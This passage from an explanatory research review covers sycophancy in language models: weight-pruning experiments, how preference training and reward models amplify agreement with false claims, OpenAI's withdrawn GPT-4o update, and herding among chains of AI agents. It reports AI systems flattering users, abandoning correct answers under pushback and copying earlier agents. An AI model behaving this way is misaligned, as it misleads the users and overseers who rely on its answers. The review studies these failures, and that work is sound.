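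Because half of the suggestions were correct, these averages also limit the possible acceptance rates for correct and wrong suggestions. Opus 5 accepted at most 54 percent of the credible source's correct suggestions, even if it rejected every wrong one. Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96 percent of the credible source's wrong suggestions and at least 56 percent of the user's. As an AI overseer, a model like Opus 5 would catch more bad labels than one like Sonnet 5 but also overrule more good ones. Which model would be the better overseer depends on how often the labels are right.

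Across these two models, the two GPT models, and two small open-weight models, those that deferred more to users also tended to defer more to credible sources. This could be because some models are more certain of their answers and defer less to everyone. Shapira and colleagues therefore also compared each model's behavior with and without a system message (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that warned against sycophancy. One message told the model to consider whether the user's claims were correct before agreeing. Another told it to treat the claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer merely because the user pushed back.

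Both messages reduced sycophancy, but they also made the models less willing to follow experts, textbooks and tools, which neither message mentioned. A developer who measured only sycophancy would miss this second effect. The two reductions were closely related, with a correlation of 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open-weight models, where the comparison also included a direct change to the model's internal activity.

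### Removing a thousand weights

These correlations suggest that one process handles both kinds of suggestion. To look for it, Shapira and colleagues searched inside two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for the weights that support sycophancy. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and each of these models has billions of them. The search had four steps:

1. They collected 512 cases in which the model had answered correctly and then gave in to a user, who either endorsed a wrong option or merely doubted the right one.
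2. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely those sycophantic answers would become if the weight were zero. The estimate is −*w* × ∂*ℓ*/∂*w*, where *w* is the weight and *ℓ* is the loss, a number that rises as an answer becomes less likely. They averaged it over the 512 cases.
3. They made a similar estimate for 512 neutral questions and everyday instructions, and protected the weights that mattered most to those answers.
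4. From the remaining weights, they took the 1,000 with the highest sycophancy scores, ranked within each part of the network, and set them all to zero.

This removed about one in ten million of the eligible weights. None of the examples used to choose which weights to remove contained a claim from a credible source, so any effect on such claims would be a side effect.

The table shows results on questions the search hadn't used. The last three rows give the average movement toward the suggested answer, in log-odds.

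| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed under user pressure | 57% | 38% | 51% | 29% |
| Movement toward a user's wrong answer | 5.6 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Movement toward a credible source's wrong answer | 6.5 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Movement toward a credible source's correct answer | 6.1 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 18.7 |

Sycophancy, or movement toward a user's wrong answer, fell by 35 percent in Llama and 42 percent in Qwen. It also fell when users phrased their pressure in ways the search hadn't covered, including by offering an argument. But the models also responded less to justified corrections. Movement toward a credible source's correct answer fell by 53 percent in Llama, more than its drop in sycophancy, and by 25 percent in Qwen, less than its drop in sycophancy.

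When Shapira and colleagues removed random weights of similar size from the same parts of each network, instead of the 1,000 targeted ones, sycophancy barely changed. The targeted removal also didn't damage the models in general. Their scores on reading, knowledge and programming tests mostly stayed within three or four points of the originals. The models could still use the prompt to learn made-up labels from a few examples, but they responded less to claims about the answer.

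Finally, Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only claims from credible sources. Of the 1,000 weights it selected, 39 percent in Llama and 30 percent in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. Repeating the sycophancy search with fresh examples gave an overlap of 85 percent in Llama and 70 percent in Qwen, while a search based on factual recall gave about 1 percent. The two behaviors therefore share far more weights than chance would produce, but less than half as many as they would if they were the same behavior.

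The experiment covers only two small models, and the four commercial ones may work differently. The removal also didn't consistently reduce other behaviors called sycophancy. For example, feedback on arguments became slightly less positive in Llama but more positive in Qwen. Nor does the experiment show that the shared process is rational, because a model that favored any answer named in its prompt could use the same weights whether the answer came from a user or a textbook.

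### Can a model resist pressure and still accept evidence?

Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained four small open-weight models to keep a correct answer if a user objected without giving a reason. The training worked in three of the models, on all four question sets. In 9 of those 12 combinations of model and question set, the model also became worse at correcting mistakes from real evidence, in at least one of the two ways of presenting it. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure 33 points less often on a fact-checking task, but its rate of correction from a reference note fell by 54 points.

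Training on both goals at once helped, but it still failed to improve both in 7 of 16 cases. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same internal components drove the two behaviors.

Other evidence suggests that, despite the overlap, a model's deference to sources and its deference to users can be changed somewhat separately. *Authority Bias in Language Models* looked for patterns in a model's internal activity that appear when a source or a user endorses a wrong answer, then removed them one at a time. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 points and with wrong users by only 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with users by 42 points and with sources by 11. Two other models gave similar results. These findings are compatible with the pruning experiment, where most of the selected weights weren't shared. However, a user or a textbook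 can be wrong, so distinguishing between them isn't enough to distinguish good claims from bad ones.

Training can also change how differently a model treats a user's opinion and a third party's. *BASIL* reports that before the smallest Llama model was fine-tuned on answers that fit Bayes' rule, its estimate would move from 50 percent to 76 when the user stated the opinion and to 49 when a third party did. After fine-tuning, it would move to 68 and 66. Most of the user's extra influence disappeared, mainly because the third party's opinion now raised the estimate too.

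Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, compared a model's answers to a debatable question when the user leaned one way and when the user leaned the other. Telling models not to be sycophantic didn't reliably reduce the difference, and in Llama 4 Scout it made the problem worse. A prompt with five short steps worked better. It had the models consider, among other things, what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite and what they would say if they ignored the user. This brought the difference close to zero in most of the six models, although Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected and leaned against the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence under the new prompt, so reducing sycophancy doesn't inevitably make a model less responsive to evidence, but it was the only model they tested for this.

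The five steps may have helped partly because they let the models reason at greater length. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open-weight models a question and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When limited to 96 tokens (word fragments) for its response, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8 percent of its correct answers and fixed 12 percent of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by one point. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14 percent and fixed 43 percent, and its accuracy rose by almost six points.

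When replies were cut short, the two behaviors were also linked inside the models. Lee could partly predict which correct answers a model would abandon from internal activity that distinguished the wrong answers it would fix from those it would keep. This signal no longer improved the prediction when the model could finish its reasoning.

Every prompt in Shapira and colleagues' behavioral experiments ended with an instruction to return only the letter of the answer. The trade-off they found may partly result from that format, and the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 could be quite different if both models had to write out their reasons first.

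## Evidence from preference training

The audience experiment found no sign that models agree to please a user who will read the answer. But training may still have rewarded agreement, and researchers can test this by measuring which answers human raters prefer and which ones reward models score higher.

### What raters and reward models prefer

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) wrote prompts in which a user describes their background and views, then asks a question about politics, philosophy or language research. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large models already sided with the user after pretraining, and training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. The 2026 paper also cites a conflicting 2023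 rerun on OpenAI's models, in which the base models (those with pretraining only) barely sided with the user, while some later models clearly did.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared for the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Other things equal, raters favored answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was small, since no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers.

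In a second test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't allowed to look anything up, so this fits the reputational theory. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary training, because Sharma and colleagues picked each agreeing answer as the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

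Raters might also favor agreement because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated these cases in three collections of human comparisons. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic's comparisons | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
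|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Rewarding agreement with a valid claim is just rewarding a correct answer, although a model might learn more broadly that agreement is rewarded. The last row is more worrying, and the result depends heavily on the raters. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public site, who strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims. Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study diverse values, and those raters slightly favored disagreement.

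Training on such preferences doesn't always increase sycophancy. As reinforcement learning went on, Claude 2 more often gave feedback that flattered the user's taste and more often repeated the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat the user's mistakes or agree with wrong answers.

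### How a reward for agreement changes a model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes agreement with false claims more common. Developers don't usually let a model chase reward without limit. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximizes

average reward − (1/*β*) × divergence from the starting model

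The divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and *β* is the strength of the training. For a given prompt, the best possible policy has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × *e*^(*β* × reward) ÷ *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealized form, training makes high-reward answers more common and low-reward ones rarer, but it adds no new answers.

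Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false claim in 30 percent of its answers, every agreeing answer receives one unit more reward than every correction, and the strength is 1. The odds of agreement start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. Training multiplies them by *e*, about 2.72, which gives 1.16, so the share of agreeing answers rises to about 54 percent. On the log-odds scale, the extra unit of reward adds 1.44 bits. This shift would be correct if the user's opinion provided that much evidence, but the reward carries no information about whether the claim is true.

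Rewards usually vary within each group of answers, and the general result covers that case:

change in the rate of agreement = covariance of agreement and *e*^(*β* × reward) ÷ *Z*

The covariance is taken over the starting model's own answers. It is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights, where an answer's weight is *e*^(*β* × reward). So agreement becomes more common if and only if agreeing answers have a higher average weight than corrections. When training is weak, this reduces to comparing average rewards, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia call the difference between them the mean reward gap.

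Strong training can reverse the direction of the change in agreement because the exponential gives the highest-reward answers so much weight. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while one correction in ten is excellent and gets 5 and the other nine get 0. Corrections average only 0.5, so weak training favors agreement, which rises from 30 percent to 31 at strength 0.1. At strength 1, the excellent corrections get enough weight to reduce agreement to 7 percent. A few very persuasive agreeing answers could instead cause strong training to raise agreement.

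The reward gap comes from raters' preferences. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to another equal the difference between their rewards. With a gap of one unit, as in the first example, raters pick the agreeing answer 73 percent of the time. If raters' choices fit the formula, the mean reward gap equals their average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correction. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower mean reward than corrections. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60 percent of the time and the tenth wins only 1 percent of the time, agreeing answers win 54 percent of comparisons but have a slightly lower mean reward. When the choices don't fit the formula, a positive bias still produces a positive gap if the bias is large enough relative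 to the error of the fit.

Raters may prefer agreement because it sounds supportive, or because they share the user's mistake and so take agreement as a sign of competence. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture, but don't test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person will nearly always believe any misconception in the prompt.

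### Why a model that is sure moves little

When agreement is all or nothing, the covariance formula becomes

change = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of corrections) ÷ *Z*

where *p* is the starting share of agreeing answers. The product *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.21 when *p* is 30 percent but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1 percent. The table keeps the reward gap at one unit and varies the starting share.

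| Agreement before training | After training at strength 1 | After training at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 10% | 23% | 69% |
| 30% | 54% | 90% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |

The odds of agreeing grow by the same factor in every row of a column, but a model that almost never agrees gives few agreeing answers for training to make more common. Strong enough training can still make such a model agree much more often, as the second row shows.

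Here, a model is sure of an answer only if it rarely agrees with a user who states a wrong one. A model might always answer a question correctly when asked alone and still agree 30 percent of the time once a user states the wrong answer. A low rate of agreement before preference training protects a model from being changed by it, so such training can have the most effect on a model that already defers to users.

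### How often agreement earns more

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measured the gap using Sharma and colleagues' prompts, which draw on factual question sets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In each prompt, the user either tentatively suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

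Correction received a higher average reward on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did better on about 30 to 40 percent. That share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The two instructions may have produced different tones, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia acknowledge that the reward models may partly have been rewarding an encouraging style.

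They next sampled answers from another model, a version of Llama 3, and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from a larger sample made agreement more common on prompts where it had received a higher reward than correction, and rarer on the others. This is partly expected, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, but the reward gap also carried over to answers written without instructions to agree or disagree. A version of that Llama model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with false claims more often overall than the version without it. That can happen even when most prompts favor correction, because the size of each reward gap matters as well as its direction.

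Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

(1/*β*) × log (average weight of agreeing answers ÷ average weight of corrections)

or zero if that is negative. In the first example it is exactly one unit, and agreement stays at 30 percent. Of all the policies that prevent a rise, this one is closest to what unrestricted training would have produced. To apply it, developers would need to detect both false claims and subtle agreement during training. A penalty that ignored whether the claim was false would also punish justified agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia didn't train a model this way, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy among selected answers.

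### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI described the withdrawn model as overly flattering and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

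On May 2, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which said that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift.

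OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and the company released the model.

The case shows that a single update can make a widely used model noticeably more agreeable, and that users may approve at first. It also fits the conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts, since ChatGPT users do this when they click thumbs-up. But it can't show that the thumbs-up reward was the cause, because OpenAI introduced and withdrew the changes together and published no comparison with a version that lacked only the new reward. The case also can't explain why earlier models were deferential. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, its main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, so rewards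 in training can either increase or reduce it.

In a small controlled experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from an AI judge whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed a value such as empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained with the emphasized values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. This is direct evidence that the reward can cause such agreement, but the effect was modest, and the researchers had chosen 20 values that seemed likely to produce it. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

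### Deference before preference training

The worked example assumed that the model agreed with false claims 30 percent of the time before preference training. One explanation is that people's stated beliefs are right more often than chance, so a model that learns to predict text should learn to expect B after someone writes "I think the answer is B". On this reading, deference is a form of rational herding learned from human writing and can be explained without raters.

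Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages of training, and measured how far a suggestion moved each model in log-odds. Every base model moved toward the suggested answer, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The same suggestion had the stronger effect on both the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 comparisons (ten pairs of suggestions for each family on each of four question sets).

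That supports the pretraining explanation, but only some of the movement looks rational, and much of the deference in base models looks more like anchoring. A sentence that merely mentioned an option, "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. In the base models, the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this bare mention, and the professor or the user added only about 1.4 bits. A suggestion from a source who is nearly always wrong should make the suggested option less likely, yet no suggestion did so in any model.

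Later training increased the extra influence of the professor and the user to roughly 3 to 6 bits in three families and left it about the same in the Llama models. It also made all the models favor their own answers more strongly, so studies that count how often a model switches answers can report less deference when there is more. Suppose a base model favors its answer by 1 bit and a suggestion moves it by 2, so it switches. If the trained model favors its answer by 6 bits and the suggestion moves it by 4, it doesn't switch, although the suggestion had twice the effect.

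Prompt format can also distort comparisons between base and trained models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that four of five base models switched answers only 0.2 to 4 percent as often as their trained versions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) suggest a reason for such results in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. Most of the base models they tested rarely answered correctly in a chat format, so they had few correct answers to switch from. In plain text, base models often switched to a suggested answer, and later training made this less common in four of six model families. After training on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, none of which contained suggested answers, a Llama base model switched as often in a chat format as one trained on 939,000 examples.

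The pattern is different when users push back after an answer. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their correct answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every later version gave them up more often. This behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which models imitate example answers, so preference training wasn't the obvious cause. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while in OLMo 2 it increased further.

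In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models at each stage of training. The table shows results from two of the tests, which measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pushback and how often it sided with the user's stated opinion.

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final release |
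|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| Abandons a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Abandons a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

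Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause. But AI models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers used in fine-tuning. Raters' preference for agreement could have entered through those answers without showing up at the preference stage.

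*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) is a larger survey, covering 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development. Huang and Cai presented a moral verdict as the model's own, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model changed the verdict than after a neutral remark. In most lines, the models already gave in before post-training (everything that follows pretraining), which then raised or lowered the rate, typically by about 11 percentage points. In OLMo 3 7B, disagreement initially added 24 points to the rate of changed verdicts. This rose to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, when developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. The jump suggests that some base models defer because they have already seen examples of assistants, and not only because people's statements are usually informative.

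Post-training had more influence on which questions a model gave in on. Huang and Cai could predict which questions Tülu 3 8B would give in on well from the version saved after its own preference training, but poorly from a model that other developers had trained from the same base. A related model's average deference rate would therefore be of little use in predicting which labels an AI overseer is likely to accept wrongly.

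### Training with checkable answers

If models deferred only because raters could not check answers, training on questions with checkable answers should reduce deference. Developers of several open models add a final training stage in which a program rewards the model for correct answers, for example in mathematics.

Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after preference training in 13 tests. The effect of a wrong suggestion grew in 12 of them, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights barely changed during preference training. Yang and colleagues also found their largest late increase at this stage, where OLMo 3 went from siding with the user's opinion 82 percent of the time to 94 percent. Tülu 3 changed by less than two points on each of their tests.

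These results count against the simple view that human approval teaches deference and objective rewards remove it. They don't contradict the covariance theorem, which applies to the prompts used in training. A reward for correct answers penalizes agreement with a false claim only if some of the training questions contain false claims. If none do, the model can become more responsive to everything in its prompt, including wrong suggestions, without losing reward. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same checkable questions and adding suggestions, some right and some wrong, to one copy's prompts. That copy would get more reward by learning when to follow a suggestion.

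## Simulations of many models acting in sequence

A model that adopts a moderator's label has deferred to the moderator, but a cascade also requires the model's answer to become a public signal that leads later decision-makers to ignore their own evidence. In the prompt experiments, researchers wrote the opinion themselves and nobody acted on the model's reply. Simulations instead use a series of agents, each one run of a model with its own prompt, and show each agent's answer to later agents.

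### When new evidence stops mattering

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, built a setup much like the queue of moderators. Their agents take turns judging whether a social media user spreads hate speech. Each agent receives a text that the others don't see. A language model, Mixtral-8x7B, reads the text and reports whether it looks like hate speech. A separate program then uses Bayes' rule to combine this report with the earlier agents' decisions and chooses the agent's answer, which all later agents see.

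The reports were right 80 percent of the time, so each one provides 2 bits of evidence. As in the moderators' queue, new reports stop affecting decisions once the earlier decisions favor one answer by at least 2 bits, which means a probability of 80 percent or more. Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that the agents always reach this point eventually. In one of their runs, the agents settled on the wrong answer even though its starting probability was only 34 percent. Two misleading reports in a row are enough to cause this. With these figures, the agents would settle on the wrong answer about 5 percent of the time.

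Cascades still form if each agent can also see the last few agents' reports, but it takes more evidence to start one. An agent that saw two earlier reports as well as its own would have up to 6 bits of evidence, so the older decisions would have to favor an answer by 64 to 1 before new reports stopped mattering.

This herding follows from the decision rule that Jain and Krishnamurthy wrote into the program. The language model only classifies texts and never receives another agent's decision, so any classifier with the same accuracy would produce the same herds. To test whether language models herd by themselves, researchers have to show them the other agents' choices.

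### A music market for people and for models

The best-known experiment of this kind with people is Music Lab, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). It let 14,341 website visitors listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided the second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. Visible counts made the popular songs more popular, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the most downloaded songs first. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik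 and colleagues describe this as similar to an informational cascade but not identical. One difference is that there is no correct song to choose, so following the crowd is not a mistake in the way it can be in the urn game.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi and colleagues adapted this design for 13 language models and 168,480 agents. Each agent's prompt gave it an age, a gender, a country and two favorite genres. The agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, the 1,440 agents in one world saw no recommendation counts. In sixteen other worlds of 720 agents each, the prompt showed how many recommendations every song had received so far. Eight of these worlds listed the titles in random order (weak influence), and the other eight listed the most recommended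 songs first (strong influence).

Visible counts moved every model's recommendations away from those of its independent world. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average shift was about nine times as large as in Music Lab under weak influence and four times as large under strong influence. The gap was smaller under strong influence because ranking the songs affected people much more than it affected the models.

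The choices of the first 30 agents largely determined which songs became popular. The table shows how strongly each song's popularity in the worlds with counts correlated with its popularity among the first 30 agents in the same world and with its popularity in the independent world. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Population | First 30, weak influence | Independent world, weak influence | First 30, strong influence | Independent world, strong influence |
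|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Average of eight other models | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Under strong influence, later Gemma 3 4B agents reproduced the first 30 agents' ranking almost exactly, whatever songs the model preferred on its own. But independent popularity still had some predictive value in every model, so the agents were still partly using their own judgment, which they would ignore completely in a strict cascade.

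People also corrected early accidents more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds with counts, downloads in the second half matched the independent ranking better than those in the first half. The models showed no consistent improvement, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. People don't always recover quickly either. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), researchers showed 12,207 people an inverted popularity ranking, and most songs' false popularity became real. Hashemi and colleagues note that the most appealing songs eventually recovered, and that longer runs might have given the models time to correct early accidents too.

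Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded less. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Models with higher scores on a general capability index also diverged less, with a correlation of −0.55 under weak influence and −0.85 under strong influence. Most of the reasoning models were also among the most capable, so the experiment can't separate the effects of reasoning and general capability. If the trend holds, newer models should herd less on this task, although populations of less susceptible models still did not reliably correct themselves.

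The comparison with humans is only approximate. People listened to music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded what they wanted to keep, whereas the models had to choose exactly four songs, read the lyrics and make recommendations to others. The limit of four matters because a song that nobody opens can't be recommended. When agents could read twelve songs, their divergence under strong influence fell by more than a third. Part of the models' extra divergence could be sensible, because an agent choosing songs for other people has some reason to consider what others have recommended.

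### Agreement without influence

Agents can also agree because they share tastes. Even without counts, the models concentrated their recommendations on far fewer songs than people did. But shared tastes should produce the same hits in every world. Without counts, each song's share of recommendations differed by an average of only 0.3 percentage points between two groups of 720 agents running the same non-reasoning model. With counts and a ranked list, the average difference between two worlds was 2.9 points. The maximum possible was 4.2 points, which would mean that the two worlds had no recommended songs in common. The worlds had the same songs and model, so the difference must come mainly from the choices that agents happened to make early on.

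A ranked list could produce herding by itself if models tend to choose titles near the top. That tendency can't explain the results under weak influence, because every agent saw the titles in a new random order. Most of the models chose about equally from all positions when they saw no counts, while people strongly favored the top of the list. Counts might still make models attend more to the top, so Hashemi and colleagues suggest a test with the least popular songs listed first.

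Copies of one model can also make the same mistake separately. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) recorded three agents' private answers to a logic puzzle before they discussed it. In 31 percent of 5,700 runs, all three gave the same answer, and about 70 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. Someone who saw only the final answers could easily mistake this agreement for a cascade. Groups that mixed different models improved more on average, but only because their first answers were more varied.

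Discussion could also make answers worse. In about half of the runs where exactly one agent started with the right answer, the group's final answers were worse on average than that agent's first answer. Tak and colleagues could tell this loss from a shared mistake because they had the agents' private answers.

### Near-total agreement in a decision chain

Without such a record, one of the most striking results is hard to interpret. In the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that the order and arrangement of agents matter more for safety than the models themselves. They gave four copies of a model the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, and had the copies take turns assessing each of 5,760 invented credit applications. Each copy read the application and everything the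 earlier copies had written about it.

Copies of models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9 percent of the time and corrected under 0.1 percent of earlier errors. Copies of a model with 3 billion parameters agreed about 90 percent of the time and corrected about 20 percent of errors. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that larger models strengthen cascades.

The agreement figures don't establish that the copies followed one another. All four read the same application, so none had evidence that the others lacked, and a consistent model might reach the same decision four times without copying. The figures should be compared with how often the copies agree when they can't see each other's answers. Bajaj and colleagues ran a version in which the four roles judged separately, but they report only its approval rates, not how often the roles agreed.

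The effect of changing the order is better evidence of influence. Llama 3.1 70B approved between 71.5 and 93.2 percent of applications, depending on the order of the roles. The spread is given as 14 points in the main text but almost 22 in the appendix. Shared mistakes can't explain this, because the model, the roles and the applications stayed the same. The last role makes the final decision, so the order could matter even without influence if the roles had different standards. However, approval was lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. Bajaj and colleagues say that the roles' approval rates were much closer together when each worked alone, but they give no figures.

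The order of the roles therefore probably influenced the decisions, but the approval rate varied less in the two largest models (by about 22 points) than in the smallest (by 59 points). Together with the music experiment, this suggests that more capable models are less sensitive to early answers.

### Predicting a population from one agent

If models respond to others in a regular way, developers might be able to predict what thousands of agents will do by testing one. Baumann and Starnini (2026) tried this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, using simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running the small model Mistral 7B. Each agent sees a political post, learns how many of the accounts it follows have shared it, and decides whether to share it too. It decides again whenever more of those accounts share the post.

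They first measured how likely a single agent was to share the post for each number of contacts and each number of sharers. Call this probability *f*(*m*, *k*) when *m* of the agent's *k* contacts have shared. The probability that the agent has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)]

For example, if the probabilities of sharing at the first three exposures are 10, 30 and 50 percent, the probability that the agent shares by the third is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5), or about 69 percent. Baumann and Starnini put these probabilities into an existing theory of how behavior spreads through networks. The theory's predictions closely matched the full simulations, including roughly how many initial sharers a post needed to spread through most of the network.

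The predictions failed when they left out how many contacts an agent had. An agent with 10 contacts almost never shared a post that 2 of them had shared. When an agent had 100 contacts and 20 of them had shared the post, its probability of sharing was between 20 and 94 percent, depending on the post. Predictions based on an average response usually overestimated how easily posts spread. A test of how a model responds to one colleague may therefore be of little use for predicting its behavior in a larger system, unless the test uses that system's prompts and group sizes.

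Baumann and Starnini call the spread of a post an information cascade, but it differs from a cascade in herding theory. Their agents have no private evidence about whether a post is true, and they are prompted to maximize engagement. The agents have no memory, so the prompt fully determines their probability of sharing. Agents that remember earlier conversations would be harder to predict.

### When people learn from a model trained on people

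In these simulations, models follow other models, but in practice a company might train a model on its moderators' labels and then use it to advise moderators. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured one round of such a loop, using an image-recognition network instead of a language model.

Fifty people each looked briefly at 100 groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained the network on these judgments, and it answered "more sad" for 65 percent of new groups.

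The network amplified the bias because people's judgments were inconsistent. A network that can't predict individual labels is right most often if it always gives the more common answer. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels, 53 percent of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. When the labels were accurate except for a 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

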